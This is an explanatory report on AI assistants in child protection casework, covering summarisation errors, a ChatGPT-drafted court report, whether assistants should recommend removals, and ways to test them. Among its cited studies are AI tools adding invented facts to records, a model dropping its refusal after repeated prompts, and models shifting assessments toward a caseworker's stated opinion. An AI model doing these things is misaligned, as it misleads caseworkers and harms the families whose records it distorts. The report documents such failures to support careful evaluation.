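Some of these errors came from the model and the set-up. One note recorded that a woman was in hospital on a "Form 1", and the model didn't connect this with her mental health goal. If a goal mentioned a safety plan, the model tended to mark any note about safety. The researchers had removed people's names, which made it hard to tell which parent a note was about. They also instructed the model to summarise each note and then judge the summary, so it missed any detail the summary left out. Current models are far stronger than Llama 3.1, so an agency shouldn't expect the same error rates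 from them.

Other difficulties would remain even with a better model. In the longest cases, new problems arose that the agreed goals didn't cover. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer visit the child as planned. An assistant that searched only for progress on the goals could miss the arrest, which by then mattered more. Moon and colleagues also found notes that even the agency's staff had to discuss. In one, a caseworker had reluctantly mediated between separated parents, although the goal was to find them a mediator.

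How the software reads a file also matters. Before their 2026 study, Stoll's team used a system that picked out passages likely to be relevant and judged cooperation from those. It was right 80 percent of the time and had trouble with contradictory passages and with parents who changed over the years. The best model in the 2026 study read each report in full and was right 89 percent of the time. Reading the full reports doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the newer system also used a different kind of model, and a much smaller model that read the full reports was right only 80 percent of the time. The reports averaged about five pages, and a family's complete file can be far longer.

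Noticing that a fact is missing is a different skill from finding one that is there. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer when the information didn't support an answer. Training models to reason step by step made them 24 percent worse at this on average.

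Those models are now old. In the 2026 ConfidenceBench test, the stronger models usually reported low confidence when only an eyewitness could have known the answer, which suggests some improvement. But a model can report low confidence and still not ask for the fact it needs. When Laban and colleagues gave models a task in pieces over several messages, the models tended to attempt a full answer before they had all the pieces.

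None of these tests used a family's file. The caseworker's question about whether the baby would be safe at home looks answerable, and any current model could write a sensible page in reply. To detect the missing bone test, the model has to compare the hospital letter with what doctors would normally check after such a fracture. An agency can help by having the assistant list what it expects to find before it reads the file, though nobody appears to have tested this in child protection.

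### Errors the assistant adds

An assistant can also put false information into a file. In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against this child, and the court had already removed the child under interim orders. The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided.

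The state's information commissioner described the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024). The manager reviewed and signed off the worker's report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the department noticed the strange language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

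The worker told the department that they used ChatGPT to save time and make their work look more professional, and that they checked what it wrote. OVIC concluded that ChatGPT had failed to understand the context. But neither the regulator nor the department could see what the worker had typed. The worker may have pasted in notes about the home that listed toys but left out what the father had done. A current model would probably not praise the doll if it were given both facts, but no model could take the father's actions into account if the worker left them out.

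The department then reviewed 796 cases from the worker's unit and found signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling and excessive praise for parents, in 100 of them. None of the other cases had the same potential to distort the risk assessment. The count is rough because reviewers often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

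The Victorian worker used a public chatbot without specific rules or training. In a February 2026 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute studied tools that councils had chosen and paid for. Its researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 councils in England and Scotland. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that gives legal advice on social care.

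Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could work normal hours for the first time in years. But Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that even the most enthusiastic had seen errors. One tool wrote that a person had symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had mentioned. Other records contained the wrong names. One document covered the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed it to say that the parents' fierce arguments were distressing the child.

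The social worker caught the invented suicidal thoughts before they reached the council's system. It is unclear how well such checks work in general. Some social workers skimmed each document for two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. They were confident that they caught the errors in their own records but worried about errors in the records of their colleagues, who may have been just as confident.

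Parker (2026) points out in *Scribe and prejudice* that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to notice than a plain falsehood. Each summary might look fair on its own, and the pattern would show only when someone compared many of them.

Nobody knows how common these errors are in social work, because most councils' evaluations measure time saved. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has checked a similar tool that summarises asylum interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries, or 22 percent, failed the check. The tool reportedly runs on GPT-4o, an old model. The ministry hasn't published its marking form, so the figure doesn't show how serious the failures were.

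Overworked people also write poor notes. Parker thinks that AI transcription tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's, or better. A council would have to compare both kinds of record with recordings of the same meetings to find out. The courts are already concerned about this. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools is affecting the integrity of written documents.

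### Sources, inferences and people's own accounts

Many of these errors would be easier to catch if the assistant had to cite the source note for every fact about the family. A reader who followed the citation for "age-appropriate toys" might have found the entry about the doll, and the tool would have had no passage to cite for the suicidal thoughts. The software can display the cited passage next to each claim, so that checking takes seconds, and can automatically confirm that the quoted words appear in the document. The caseworker still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, because a model can cite a real passage that doesn't.

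The assistant should also mark its own inferences. Suppose the hospital letter gives the time when the parents first noticed that the baby was in pain and the time when they arrived. "The parents delayed seeking help" is an inference from those times, because the parents might have left at once and been held up by a late bus. If the caseworker copies the sentence into her report, the next reader will take it for a fact. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) states that, under Victoria's privacy rules, an agency collects new personal information when an AI tool generates it. The agency must therefore take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate.

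Citations and labels don't show what a summary has left out. A summary can describe the weather accurately, with sources, and still omit the child's distress. The assistant should therefore give each parent and each child a fixed place in the summary, with their account in their own words where possible, the name of the person who recorded it, and the date. If there is no account, it should write "no account on file". In the invented case, the baby can't speak, but the nurses may have noted how the baby responds to each parent, and any older child in the home may be able to give an account.

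The people concerned can often find mistakes that a caseworker can't. Asylum seekers in Britain can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they never see the summary the decision maker reads. A caseworker can avoid leaving the father in the same position by reading the assistant's version of his account back to him. The child may also read the file one day. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that the records social workers keep are a record of someone's life.

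For the caseworker's decision tomorrow, the assistant could write:

"Three gaps could change your advice.

"The file has no bone test results and no note that a doctor considered testing. Could you ask the ward tonight whether a test is under way and when the result is due?"

"The hospital letter says the parents could not explain the fracture. It doesn't say what the staff asked them or whether anyone spoke to them separately. I have no account from either parent in their own words."

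"The file doesn't show who lives in the home now. I infer the two neglect referrals were about someone else in the household, because both were made before the baby was born. I suggest asking the parents who lives there and whether a relative could stay with them."

"I found nine smaller gaps, including the baby's routine health checks. I don't expect any of them to change your advice, but I can show you the list."

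## Whether the assistant should recommend a decision

After reading about the gaps in the file, the caseworker in the invented case may still ask whether she should recommend removal. The assistant could decline to say, look for faults in her own plan, or give her an answer. Some critics would keep the assistant out of the decision altogether.

### Four positions

| Position | What the caseworker would get this evening |
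|---|---|
| No AI in these decisions | Nothing. She reads the file and talks to her manager. |
| AI for records and questions only | "The file has two neglect referrals and no bone test results." |
| AI that criticises the worker's plan | "Your plan assumes that a parent caused the fracture. Nothing in the file establishes that." |
| AI that recommends with reasons | "I would keep the baby on the ward until a doctor has considered bone disease, because the answer could change your advice." |

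The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, a US group that campaigns against needless removals, opposes predictive tools in child protection. It argues that records of poor families confuse poverty with neglect, so a model built on them marks poor families as dangerous and draws more of them into the system. It also suspects that such tools look more accurate than they are, because investigators who know an algorithm sent them to a home may be afraid to report that nothing is wrong.

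NCCPR was writing about risk scores in 2019, but an assistant that reads the same records could make the same mistake. The objection is somewhat weaker here, because the caseworker can ask an assistant, but not a score, whether an old referral describes anything worse than poverty.

James Arrowsmith, a British social care lawyer, would limit AI to supporting administrative tasks. In Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), he says a draft note may be at least 95 percent accurate, but that the risk lies in the remaining few percent. The best reason for his limit is that a caseworker can check a summary against the documents but can't check whether a recommendation is right that way. But he is concerned that social workers already use transcription tools to complete parts of care plans, so the limit may be hard to keep.

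The idea behind the third position comes from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), by the computer scientist Tim Miller. In "evaluative AI", as Miller calls it, the person chooses an explanation or option to examine and the system supplies the evidence for and against it, usually without recommending anything. This keeps the person in charge of the reasoning and gives her no answer to copy.

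*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, but no prediction. The second group made more accurate decisions. Its decisions matched the model's less often when the model was wrong, but also slightly less often when the model was right.

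Le and colleagues measured each piece of evidence by comparing how likely it is under different explanations:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the explanation is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the explanation and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of parents who injured their baby give no account of how the fracture happened, compared with 90 percent of parents whose baby's fracture has another cause, such as a bone disease. The lack of an account would then count slightly against abuse, although most readers of the file would assume the opposite.

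Houses are an easy case for this method. The model treated the features of a house as independent, but a risk score is largely the same evidence as the old referrals that produced it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that weighing evidence takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

Public defences of a language model that recommends for or against removal are hard to find. The nearest is Erin Dalton's defence of the screening score used by Allegheny County's human services department, which she runs. She told the Associated Press, in an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". On this view, if a tool can make good use of that information, keeping its conclusion from the worker helps nobody.

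### The case against recommending

The argument against recommendations has three premises: the decision may be irreversible, the assistant lacks facts and standing, and workers will defer to it.

The assistant should take care because removing the baby cannot be undone, but the same is true of leaving the baby at home, and the caseworker has to advise her manager tomorrow whether or not the assistant answers. The assistant can freely recommend steps that don't commit anyone to either choice, such as calling the ward or asking for a second opinion.

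The assistant has never met the parents and can't examine the baby, and neither it nor the caseworker has the result of the bone test. The assistant can still give advice that depends on that result.

A more serious problem is that courts and professional regulators can't hold an assistant accountable for its advice. A court can question a caseworker or a doctor about an opinion, and a regulator can discipline either of them for a reckless one. An adviser doesn't need the authority to decide, since a paediatrician has no power to remove the baby and still gives advice, but the paediatrician is accountable for that advice. Because the assistant isn't, the caseworker must be able to defend her recommendation from documents she has read herself, and "the AI recommended it" should carry no weight with her manager or a judge.

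The evidence on deference is mixed. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers rarely changed decisions to match a risk score, while radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. Nobody appears to have measured what caseworkers do with a language model's written advice on removing a child.

Even if all three premises were true, they would not show that caseworkers decide better without a recommendation. An assistant that refuses to recommend a decision also keeps much of its influence. For example, a summary that opens with the fracture and the two neglect referrals favours removal, but gives the caseworker no recommendation to dispute.

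A refusal to recommend a decision may not last. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked several models which of two homeless households should get longer-term housing. GPT-4 at first refused on the grounds that it was not qualified, but it answered after repeated prompts.

### The case for recommending

The opposing argument is that people judge inconsistently on their own, so withholding useful advice harms children and parents. Some of the evidence for this comes from critics of algorithms. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), an ACLU report critical of predictive tools, quotes the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, an NCCPR board member, who wrote in 2002 that vague definitions of neglect, "unbridled discretion" and a lack of training were a dangerous combination in caseworkers' hands. Banning the assistant would not change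 that discretion.

Studies of related decisions also find that experts are inconsistent. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), experts rated how well people with neurodevelopmental conditions functioned and decided whether to grant them a disability benefit. Their decisions had no statistically significant relationship with their ratings. A 2013 study by Shinn and colleagues, cited in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), found that a model with 15 risk factors would have chosen people for homelessness prevention in New York better than staff did.

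Neither result shows that a language model would do better. The models in the disability study were as inconsistent as the experts, and the homelessness model was a statistical one that predicted a single event.

Withholding advice might lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a caseworker deciding 100 hard cases alone would get 20 wrong. The assistant gives the right answer in 12 of those 20, but the wrong answer in 8 of the 80 she would get right. If she follows it in half of their disagreements, its advice will correct 6 decisions and make 4 others wrong. If its reasons help her tell good advice from bad, she might follow 9 of the 12 right answers and only 2 of the 8 wrong ones. Without the advice, seven more families would then get a wrong decision.

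The assistant can also do more harm than good, for example if the caseworker follows half the advice and each spoiled decision does twice as much harm as a corrected one prevents. All these figures are invented, and no study has measured the real ones for removals. But they show that whether the assistant should recommend a decision depends on more than its accuracy. A recommendation with reasons that the caseworker can check may be worth giving even if the same recommendation without reasons is not.

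### How consistently models judge people in need

If an assistant gave different advice each time a caseworker asked the same question, its recommendation would depend on luck. Pokharel and colleagues tested models for this using records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Each model judged which of two households was in greater need, and the researchers combined its answers for many pairs into a full ranking. They did this twice for each model and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order both times and 0 would mean no relationship.

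| Group | Households | Llama-3-8B, two runs | DeepSeek-7B, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family ranked near the top in one run could easily be far down the list in the other. Each run used a different random sample of about 40 percent of the possible pairs, which may explain part of the disagreement. The rankings also had almost no relationship with the points systems that St. Louis uses. Unanswered questions affected how both models ranked families and young people, sometimes in opposite directions in different runs.

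The researchers chose these very small models, which were old even in 2025, because they could run them on their own computers and keep the records private. They tested eight other models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, on only ten pairs of households whose details were already public. These models usually gave the same answer when asked about a pair again. But they favoured the household in greater need in some pairs and the one more likely to stay housed in others, as members of the public had done in an earlier study. An assistant could likewise give the same advice about one baby every time and still apply a different principle in the next baby's case.

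In 2026 the same team separated two kinds of inconsistency. A model contradicts itself within a run if it puts family A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The team counted these circles and calculated:

consistency = 1 − (number of circles / largest possible number of circles)

With five families, at most five circles are possible, so a single circle gives a score of 0.8. The other kind of inconsistency is a change in the ranking between runs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can be consistent in one way but not the other. Of three models, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most stable rankings on all four datasets but contradicted itself most on three of them. Llama-3-8B contradicted itself least on all four. Again, all the models were small. The researchers also point out that neither measure would detect a model that is always biased in the same way.

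Results for larger models are more encouraging. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave models each task 30 times, including a medical triage decision, and most answered consistently, though Grok 4's decisions varied noticeably more. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 26 models from four companies and found large differences between them. Newer models changed their decisions less often when they had to separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals first, but the study did not show that the decisions got better.

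No study appears to have repeated the St. Louis ranking with the leading models of late 2026, so the 2025 correlations are weak evidence about a current assistant. Without a newer published figure, an agency can still ask its own assistant about the same file many times and count how often the recommendation changes.

### What to recommend this evening

The arguments on both sides support treating different kinds of advice differently. The assistant should recommend next steps, such as a call to the ward, without being asked. It should criticise the caseworker's plan whether or not it agrees with her. It should not volunteer a verdict on whether to remove the child, but it should give one if she asks after writing down her own view. If it refused, she would be left to guess its opinion from how it arranged the facts.

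In the invented case, it could write:

"For tonight, I recommend asking the hospital to keep the baby on the ward and asking the paediatrician about bone disease. Based on this file, I would not recommend an unsupervised return home, because nobody has explained the fracture. I would not recommend removal yet either, if the baby can stay safely on the ward. If the hospital plans to discharge the baby before you have a safe arrangement, I recommend calling your manager and the agency's lawyer tonight. The decision is yours and the court's, so I'd like you to check my reasons against the hospital letter."

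With this answer, the assistant takes a position that the caseworker can dispute and says what event would change that position. If repeated runs on the same file gave conflicting advice, the assistant should tell her so rather than pick one.

### What the law and the developers' rules require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The high-risk list includes tools that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, and tools that help judges research facts and law. The list doesn't mention child removal by name, so an assistant's status may depend on what the agency uses it for.

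When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. An agency in the EU should check which date now applies to it.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A decision to remove a child falls outside this rule if the caseworker makes up her own mind, but her signature alone may not be enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An assistant's recommendation could count as one too if a manager approved whatever it recommended. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive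 data such as health records, which most child protection files contain.

Social Work England's professional standards require social workers to document how they reach their decisions. If the assistant's advice influenced a recommendation, an honest record should mention it.

The companies that make the models also publish rules for them. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec counts honesty and human agency among its basic values. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats needless caution as having real downsides and tells the model to consider how reversible a harm would be. Both documents seem to favour answering a direct question frankly and leaving the decision to the person who asked. But their principles are general, and they cannot replace an agency's legal duties.

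### What a parent in New York can find out

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) listed six algorithmic tools in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The oldest, in use since 2018, ranks open investigations by how likely a child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. Of the roughly 50,000 investigations each year, a special unit reviews the 3,000 or so with the highest predicted risk. The other five tools forecast caseloads, rank families who already receive services, or group the organisations that serve them.

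According to ACS, the oldest tool only selects cases for this extra review. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. If the reviewers find gaps in required work, they ask the field office to fix them.

The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), which drew on the agency's internal audit, described larger consequences. A review could lead to more interviews, service referrals or a consultation with the agency's lawyers. The tool used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the caretaker's mental health. ACS did not tell parents, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the tool had flagged a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the evidence her office receives from the agency suggests such tools were used.

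According to the audit, the training data probably contained some bias, and predictions about the flagged cases were more likely to be wrong than right because severe harm is so rare. But the audit also found that the tool was better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one, at identifying past cases that ended in harm. Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson for ACS, said that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias, that the agency checks performance across racial groups, and that staff make every decision about intervention. She also said that ACS had not studied whether the extra reviews affect removals.

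Some of the criticism is now out of date. The digital rights group EFF objected that the tool was trained only on cases from 2013 and 2014, but ACS has since retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) says the city's yearly disclosures lack detail about the training data and how caseworkers use the tools. The latest disclosure gives the years of the training data and the number of records, about 815,000, but it doesn't list the variables, so a mother still can't find out from it whether her age or neighbourhood counts against her.

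A parent can fight a removal in court, but she has little chance to challenge a flag that nobody has told her about. In November 2025 the city council voted 48 to 0 to create an office that would assess the city's algorithms, take public complaints and carry out corrective action, according to New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). City & State (2026) reported in July 2026 that the city was overdue in setting up the office, and in September Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) said the administration still had to create it.

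Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher and former child protection investigator, wants families to understand why an algorithm flagged them and to be able to contest decisions, according to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026). Both should be easier with an assistant than with a hidden score, because the caseworker reads the assistant's advice and can explain what she did with it. The agency should keep her questions and the assistant's full answers in the case file, and give them to the parents' lawyer if the agency asks a court for removal. In the invented case, the lawyer could then see that the assistant had pointed out the missing bone test the evening before, and ask whether anyone called the ward.

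## How to test the assistant's behaviour

The assistant in the invented case points out the missing bone test. Before any caseworker depends on a real assistant, the agency that buys it has to find out how often it points out important gaps like this one, and how often it raises gaps that don't matter.

### Why past removals are a poor answer key

The easiest test would measure only how closely the assistant imitates the agency, including the agency's past mistakes. The agency would give the assistant 1,000 files from closed cases, ask whether it would have removed each child, and count how often the answer matched what the agency did.

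Testers also cannot reliably grade the assistant's advice by what happened to the children afterwards, because nobody knows how a removed child would have fared at home. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the selective labels problem.

Help from the agency also changes outcomes. Suppose 100 babies went home under close supervision and 5 were injured, but 20 would have been injured without supervision. An assistant that put the risk of an unsupervised return at 20 percent would be right, but its estimate would look four times too high against the records.

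Language models asked to write code that predicts risk to children often fail to account for the effect of investigations. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic invented hotline records and asked for code to predict which children would be reported again within six months. Screeners need to know that risk for a child they don't investigate, but the records include children whom an investigation may have helped. Without a hint, none of the 169 usable answers from six older models accounted for this. Of the 150 answers from five newer models, 34 (23 percent) accounted for it, and another 57 percent mentioned the problem but included code that didn't correct for it.

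When the prompt explained in plain words how screening affects what happens next, the newer models almost always wrote suitable code. An agency that asks a language model to write its evaluation code should therefore explain how past decisions were linked to outcomes, and have a statistician read the code.

The usual fix is to use only children who got the decision in question, such as those nobody investigated. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that past decision makers may have seen things the records lack. If a caseworker removed a child after smelling alcohol on the father's breath but never recorded the smell, the removal will look like a mistake.

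### Changing one thing at a time

A more useful test is to change one thing in a file and check whether the assistant's answer changes as it should. The tester can do this without knowing whether the agency should have removed the baby. The files can be copies of closed cases with the names changed, or realistic invented ones. Answers vary by chance, so the tester should run every version several times.

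| Change | What a good assistant does | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one decisive fact | Names the missing fact | Gaps found, and false alarms on files without an important gap |
| Reverse the order of the documents | Gives the same advice | Changes in advice, compared with changes between identical runs |
| Add a fact that should overturn the first answer | Revises its assessment | Justified revisions, and revisions after an irrelevant fact |
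| State a wrong opinion as the worker | Keeps its assessment | Movement towards the opinion |
| Change only the family's race or income | Judges the danger the same way | Differences between the paired answers |

### Removing a decisive fact

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a careful medical version of this test, based on 16 scoring systems that doctors rely on. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with a common heart rhythm disorder. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the risk is high even if the notes don't say whether the patient has diabetes. If the notes mention only high blood pressure and leave out the patient's age and any earlier stroke,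 nobody can tell whether the risk is high.

The eight models did nearly perfectly when the notes were complete. When missing facts could change the result, GPT-5.2 correctly declined to give a verdict only 11 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 57 percent. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the models to admit uncertainty raised these figures to 57 and 77 percent. But it also made some models decline when they had enough information, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on those cases fell from 81 to 62 percent.

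Watanabe and his co-authors examined 125 wrong answers and found that the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing fact in 102 of them. The equivalent error in the invented case would be to assume that the baby's bones are normal.

An assistant may also mistake a detailed file for a complete one. In a follow-up study, *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) showed models two incomplete cases and asked which one contained enough information for a verdict. They then added a relevant fact to one of the cases, but still not enough to decide it. With both models at their highest reasoning settings, the error rate rose from 12.5 to 23.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 1.7 to 5 percent for GPT-5.5. Agencies should therefore test the assistant with long, detailed files that lack one important piece of information.

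To apply the method to child protection, a tester could take a file that contains a bone test result, delete the result and every mention of it, and ask the assistant for advice. The answer should count as a success only if it names the bone test, because "more medical information may help" would fit any file. Every real file has some gaps, so for comparison the tester needs files in which no missing fact could change the advice.

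Suppose the assistant flags the gap in 150 of 200 incomplete files and wrongly flags an important gap in 60 of 200 complete ones. It finds 75 percent of the gaps and raises false alarms on 30 percent of the complete files. With 200 files of each kind, both figures have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

Half of the test files are incomplete, but the share in real work may be much smaller. Suppose 200 of an agency's next 1,000 files have an important gap. The agency could make the assistant stricter about what it flags, so that it finds 55 percent of gaps with 8 percent false alarms.

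| Setting | Gaps found | Gaps missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 50 | 240 | 38% |
| Stricter | 110 | 90 | 64 | 63% |

The original setting finds 40 more gaps than the stricter one but also raises 176 more false alarms. If each false alarm leads to a ten-minute phone call, that is about 29 hours of calls, or 44 minutes for each extra gap. That seems a small amount of time to spend before a removal. But if caseworkers stop reading flags because most are wrong, the original setting could protect fewer children than the stricter one.

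A vendor that quotes only the 75 percent leaves out the false alarm rate, which matters because an assistant that flags every file finds every gap. So a new version is clearly better only if it finds more gaps without raising more false alarms, or raises fewer false alarms without missing more gaps.

### Reordering the file and adding new evidence

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), Feng, Lu and colleagues gave nine models the facts of 1,050 medical cases one at a time. After each fact, the model could wait or commit to a diagnosis. When the researchers rearranged the early facts, the outcome changed in 29 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model. They counted a change when the model chose a different diagnosis or gave an answer in only one of the two orders.

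The order of documents may matter less when a model receives them all at once. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that nine of ten models favoured the answer supported by the first document when they searched for evidence themselves. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, only one showed a detectable effect. An agency should therefore test the assistant with the same software its caseworkers will use, including any search function.

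The tester should keep the date on each document, because a referral made before the baby's birth means something different from one made last week.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a test worth copying for how the assistant responds to new evidence. Zeng and Zhang asked a small open model to estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within a day. They then kept its earlier estimate fixed and changed the patient's breathing measurements. As a control, they added neutral or repeated information, which hardly moved the estimate. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse raised it by 45 percentage points, while matching evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26. Some of this difference remained after they allowed for how much room each estimate had to move. An assistant with the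 same fault would react more to a new allegation than to a medical explanation for the fracture.

Zeng and Zhang also kept the medical evidence fixed and varied the earlier estimate they gave the model. Changing it from 10 to 90 percent moved the model's new estimate by 26 points. An agency can run this test on its own assistant by giving it the same family file twice, with a different "earlier assessment" each time.

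The tester has to check the recommendation as well as the explanation. *DERELAB* (2026), a set of reasoning tests, includes questions in which new information weakens a conclusion. GPT-5-mini recognised this 95 percent of the time but judged the conclusion itself correctly only 20 percent of the time. An assistant could likewise write that a radiologist's opinion "weakens the case for removal" and still recommend removal on the same grounds.

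*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that models also tend to change an answer when someone withdraws part of the support for it, even if the answer is still justified. A fair test therefore includes new information that should not change the advice. For example, suppose a baby is on the ward with an unexplained fracture, and a neighbour withdraws a claim that the father shouted at the baby. The assistant should still advise keeping the baby on the ward, because the fracture is still unexplained.

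### Changing the worker's opinion or the family's identity

To measure sycophancy, the tester can give the assistant three versions of the same file about a child's broken bone. One contains no opinion from the caseworker, one adds that she is sure a parent broke the bone, and one adds that she is sure it was an accident. Suppose the assistant puts the probability of abuse at 40 percent with no opinion, 55 percent when she blames a parent, and 30 percent when she says it was an accident. The 25-point gap between the last two estimates comes from her opinion alone, since the facts in the file are the same.

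Some test files should contain enough evidence to settle the question, so that the tester can count how often the assistant abandons a correct answer when the worker objects. In other files the worker should be right, because otherwise an assistant that always contradicted the worker would pass. The tester should also repeat the objection over several messages, since a model that keeps its answer after the first objection may abandon it later.

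*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is a good model for tests of bias. Rickman took 617 adult social care records of older people from a London council, made a copy of each with the person's gender changed, and had four models summarise both versions. Rickman left out records that would not describe a comparable situation after the change, such as those that mentioned domestic violence. Rickman also dropped a program for measuring the tone of a text because it scored the original pairs of records differently by gender.

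Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences in how it described men and women. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Both models date from 2024, so the results are out of date, but they show why an agency can't rely on a bias test of a different model from the one it uses.

Race and income are harder to change without also changing what the assistant should say. If the tester makes a child Native American, the Indian Child Welfare Act may apply and the legal advice should change. If the tester lowers the family's income, the assistant may rightly suggest help with rent, but it should not become more certain that a parent broke the bone. The tester should write down beforehand which parts of the answer may differ. Careless editing can also spoil a test by making a scenario contradict itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual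 Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an existing set of scenarios in which one person had "younger siblings" and was also an only child.

People who grade the pairs may disagree about what counts as bias. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports a bias rate of 26 percent in a test of answers about palliative care, but the rate differed significantly between graders. An agency should use several graders and not tell them which family each answer is about.

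### What existing benchmarks cover

The published child welfare benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find information stated in a text. *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2025) introduces four of them, each with 500 records drawn from Michigan investigation summaries. They test whether models that an agency can run on its own computers can identify whether a summary mentions domestic violence, substance problems, opioids or firearms. A model with four billion parameters, using step-by-step reasoning, reached a kappa of 0.96 for opioids and 0.74 for domestic violence.

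These scores come from a set of records that the researchers made half positive. In ordinary files most of these problems are rarer, so a larger share of flags would be wrong. The answer keys for opioids and firearms came from keyword lists, so high scores on those two partly measure agreement with a list. *Benchmarking Local Large Language Models for Child Welfare Text Analysis*, a 2026 conference paper by Qi, Perron and colleagues, added housing instability, which was difficult because the signs range from plain homelessness to frequent moves. Larger models were not consistently better.

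*Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a local model could identify which substances a family's record mentioned. An expert checked 900 records. When the model named one of five common types, such as alcohol or opioids, it was right 92 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for hallucinogens and 35 percent for inhalants. In one record, someone had used acid to prepare crack cocaine, and the model classified the acid as a hallucinogen. The study also ran about 15,000 records twice, a check any agency could repeat, and got the same answer for 92 to 99 percent of them, depending on the category.

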